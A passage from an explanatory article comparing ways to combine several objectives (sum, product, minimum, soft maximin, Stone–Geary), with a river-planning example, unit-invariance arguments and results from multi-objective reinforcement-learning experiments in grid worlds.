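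$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(1 + x) & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Below zero, the penalty grows exponentially. A gain of about 5 in another value makes up for a level of −1, but making up for −2 takes about 600, and making up for −3 takes nearly 200 million. Above zero, the formula is more lenient than a plain product. Adding $\ln(1+x)$ over the values ranks outcomes by the product of the levels after 1 is added to each, so a level of zero no longer makes the whole product zero. Applied directly to the river plans, the formula ranks plan B first, as the sum does.

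The formula's protection depends on where zero is and on the units. If the government first subtracts the minimum of 10 from both levels, B and D get large negative scores and C wins, as it does under Stone–Geary. If it then divides all the amounts by 100, the shortfalls become tiny fractions, the exponential penalty on them is mild, and B wins again. The formula is meant for scores that mostly lie between −3 and 3.

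The researchers tested it on simulated agents in small grid worlds. Each agent received one reward for completing a task quickly and another that penalized side effects, such as dropping bottles, leaving doors open or moving a box. The scores below were measured after training and also deduct points for lasting damage, a deduction that the agents' rewards did not include. The threshold method puts the side-effect reward first until that reward reaches a set level.

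| Task | Sum | Soft maximin | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying bottles that break | 27.4 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Carrying bottles that don't break | 43.7 | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| Passing through doors | 25.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Pushing a box | −4.0 | 4.4 | 40.0 |

Soft maximin clearly beat the sum on two tasks, but it mostly failed at the box task, where the threshold method succeeded. The scale of the task reward was a large part of the problem. With that reward divided by 100, all three methods, including the sum, scored 40 on the box task. The comparison did not include a plain product, which would have made little sense with negative rewards, so the results don't show whether soft maximin protects a neglected objective better than a product does.

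### What stronger protection costs

The case against the harmonic mean and the minimum is that maximizing either one can mean spending nearly all the money on the value that is hardest to improve. Suppose again that two equally weighted values share 100 dollars, but a unit of the first costs 100 dollars and a unit of the second costs 1 dollar.

| Objective | Dollars spent on the first value | Levels |
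|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | (0, 100) |
| Product | 50 | (0.5, 50) |
| Harmonic mean | 91 | (0.91, 9.1) |
| Minimum | 99 | (0.99, 0.99) |

Compared with the product, the minimum gives up 49 units of the second value to gain half a unit of the first. The product, where $r = 0$, is also the dividing line for how a value's price affects its share of the spending. As the price rises, the share rises if $r$ is below 0, falls if $r$ is above 0, and stays the same if $r = 0$.

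Chen and Hooker are guided by the idea that those in greatest need should have some priority, "but not at unlimited cost". They note that expensive treatments that prolong the lives of a few gravely ill patients may use money that could have spared thousands of people a less serious disease. Strictly maximizing the minimum would require funding the treatments as long as they helped the worst-off patient at all.

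Strong protection can also stop an agent from acting. In the task with breakable bottles, the threshold agent sometimes picked up the bottles and then stalled, because any step towards the goal risked dropping one. It eventually learned to finish, but its average score during training was 1.8, compared with 6.5 for soft maximin. The researchers expect stalling to be more common with many objectives, since almost any action makes at least one of them worse. They suggest that the agent could then ask a person for help.

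A further experiment shows the opportunities an agent can miss under a smooth minimum. The agents had to keep up their supplies of food and water and could also collect gold. One agent used $-e^{-x}$ for every level, which ranks outcomes the same way as the smooth minimum in *C-MORAL* and increases very little once a level is well above zero. When gold became 16 times as valuable as at the start, this agent spent about 40 of its last 5,000 steps collecting it. The soft maximin agent spent about 258, and ended up with much more gold and only slightly less food and water.

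Minimum levels may be impossible to meet together. Suppose the value that costs 100 dollars per unit has a minimum of 1, and the other, which costs 1 dollar per unit, has a minimum of 10. Meeting both costs 110 dollars, but the budget is 100. Stone–Geary then excludes every outcome, and someone has to decide which minimum to give up.

The minimum levels are also difficult to choose. With the same minimum for salmon and electricity, Stone–Geary selects D for any minimum below about 0.73, C from there to 12.5, and A above that. Raising the minimum from 12 to 13 changes the choice from C, with 20 thousand salmon, to A, with 50 thousand. The plain product with a hard constraint is less sensitive in this range, because it selects C until the minimum exceeds 20.

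### The product as a compromise

A product needs no minimum levels and limits how much of the resources the hardest value to raise can take. The loss in total can also be small. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao, Ding and Granot, 2023) calculates the largest share of the total that a group can lose by maximizing something other than the sum. For two parties with the same maximum and a convex feasible set, maximizing the product loses at most 6.7 percent. In the worst case, maximizing the sum gives about (1, 0.27) and maximizing the product gives about (0.68, 0.5), which most people would probably consider a good trade. Maximizing the minimum can lose more. If neither level can exceed 1 and half the first plus the second can't exceed 1, the sum and the product are both highest at (1, 0.5), but the minimum is highest at (0.67, 0.67), where the total is 11 percent lower.

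The losses can be larger in larger groups. By the same calculation, maximizing the product can lose up to 25 percent of the total with four parties and 81 percent with a hundred. The losses can also be larger when the parties' maxima differ. The bound doesn't apply to the four river plans because they aren't a convex set, and moving from B to D lowers the sum by 70 percent.

A stronger argument for the product is that its ranking doesn't depend on the units of measurement. It is strange to add thousands of salmon to gigawatt-hours, or to ask which of the two numbers is smaller. Suppose the government records electricity in units 100 times as large. The plans become (50, 0.5), (1, 30), (20, 2) and (5, 9), though nothing about the river has changed.

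| Objective | Choice in the original units | Choice with electricity in larger units |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | B | A |
| Harmonic mean | A | D |
| Minimum | A | D |
| Product | D | D |
| Product of the amounts above the minimum levels | C | C |

With electricity measured in the larger unit, the minimum no longer protects salmon best. It protects electricity instead, and selects a plan with 5 thousand salmon. The harmonic mean's floor of 25 thousand also depends on the unit, because it assumed that one gigawatt-hour was comparable to a thousand fish. The product ranks the plans as before, and so does Stone–Geary if the government also converts the minimum level for electricity to the larger unit.

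This is useful when nobody knows how to compare the values. Fan and colleagues point out that a designer who maximizes the product of several rewards doesn't need to tune their relative scales. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) makes a similar case in game theory. The price of anarchy measures how much welfare a group loses when its members act selfishly. In the paper's example, rescaling one player's utility changes this measure under a sum, but not under a product.

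The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution doesn't depend on units either, because it compares fractions of each value's maximum. For the river, it selects D. But if nobody had proposed plan B, the highest level of electricity would be 900 instead of 3,000, and the solution would select C. The number of salmon that survive therefore depends on a plan that the government would have rejected anyway. The product selects D whether or not B is proposed.

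Chen and Hooker object that ignoring units means ignoring the comparisons people need to judge fairness. They are right when the levels are comparable. As Cao and colleagues note, doctors commonly measure the benefit of a transplant in quality-adjusted life years, which have the same meaning for every patient. A product would make the same choice if one patient's years were recorded as days, so it can only compare each patient's gain with what that patient could have had under a different choice. It can't give any further weight to the fact that one patient gains a month and another gains ten years.
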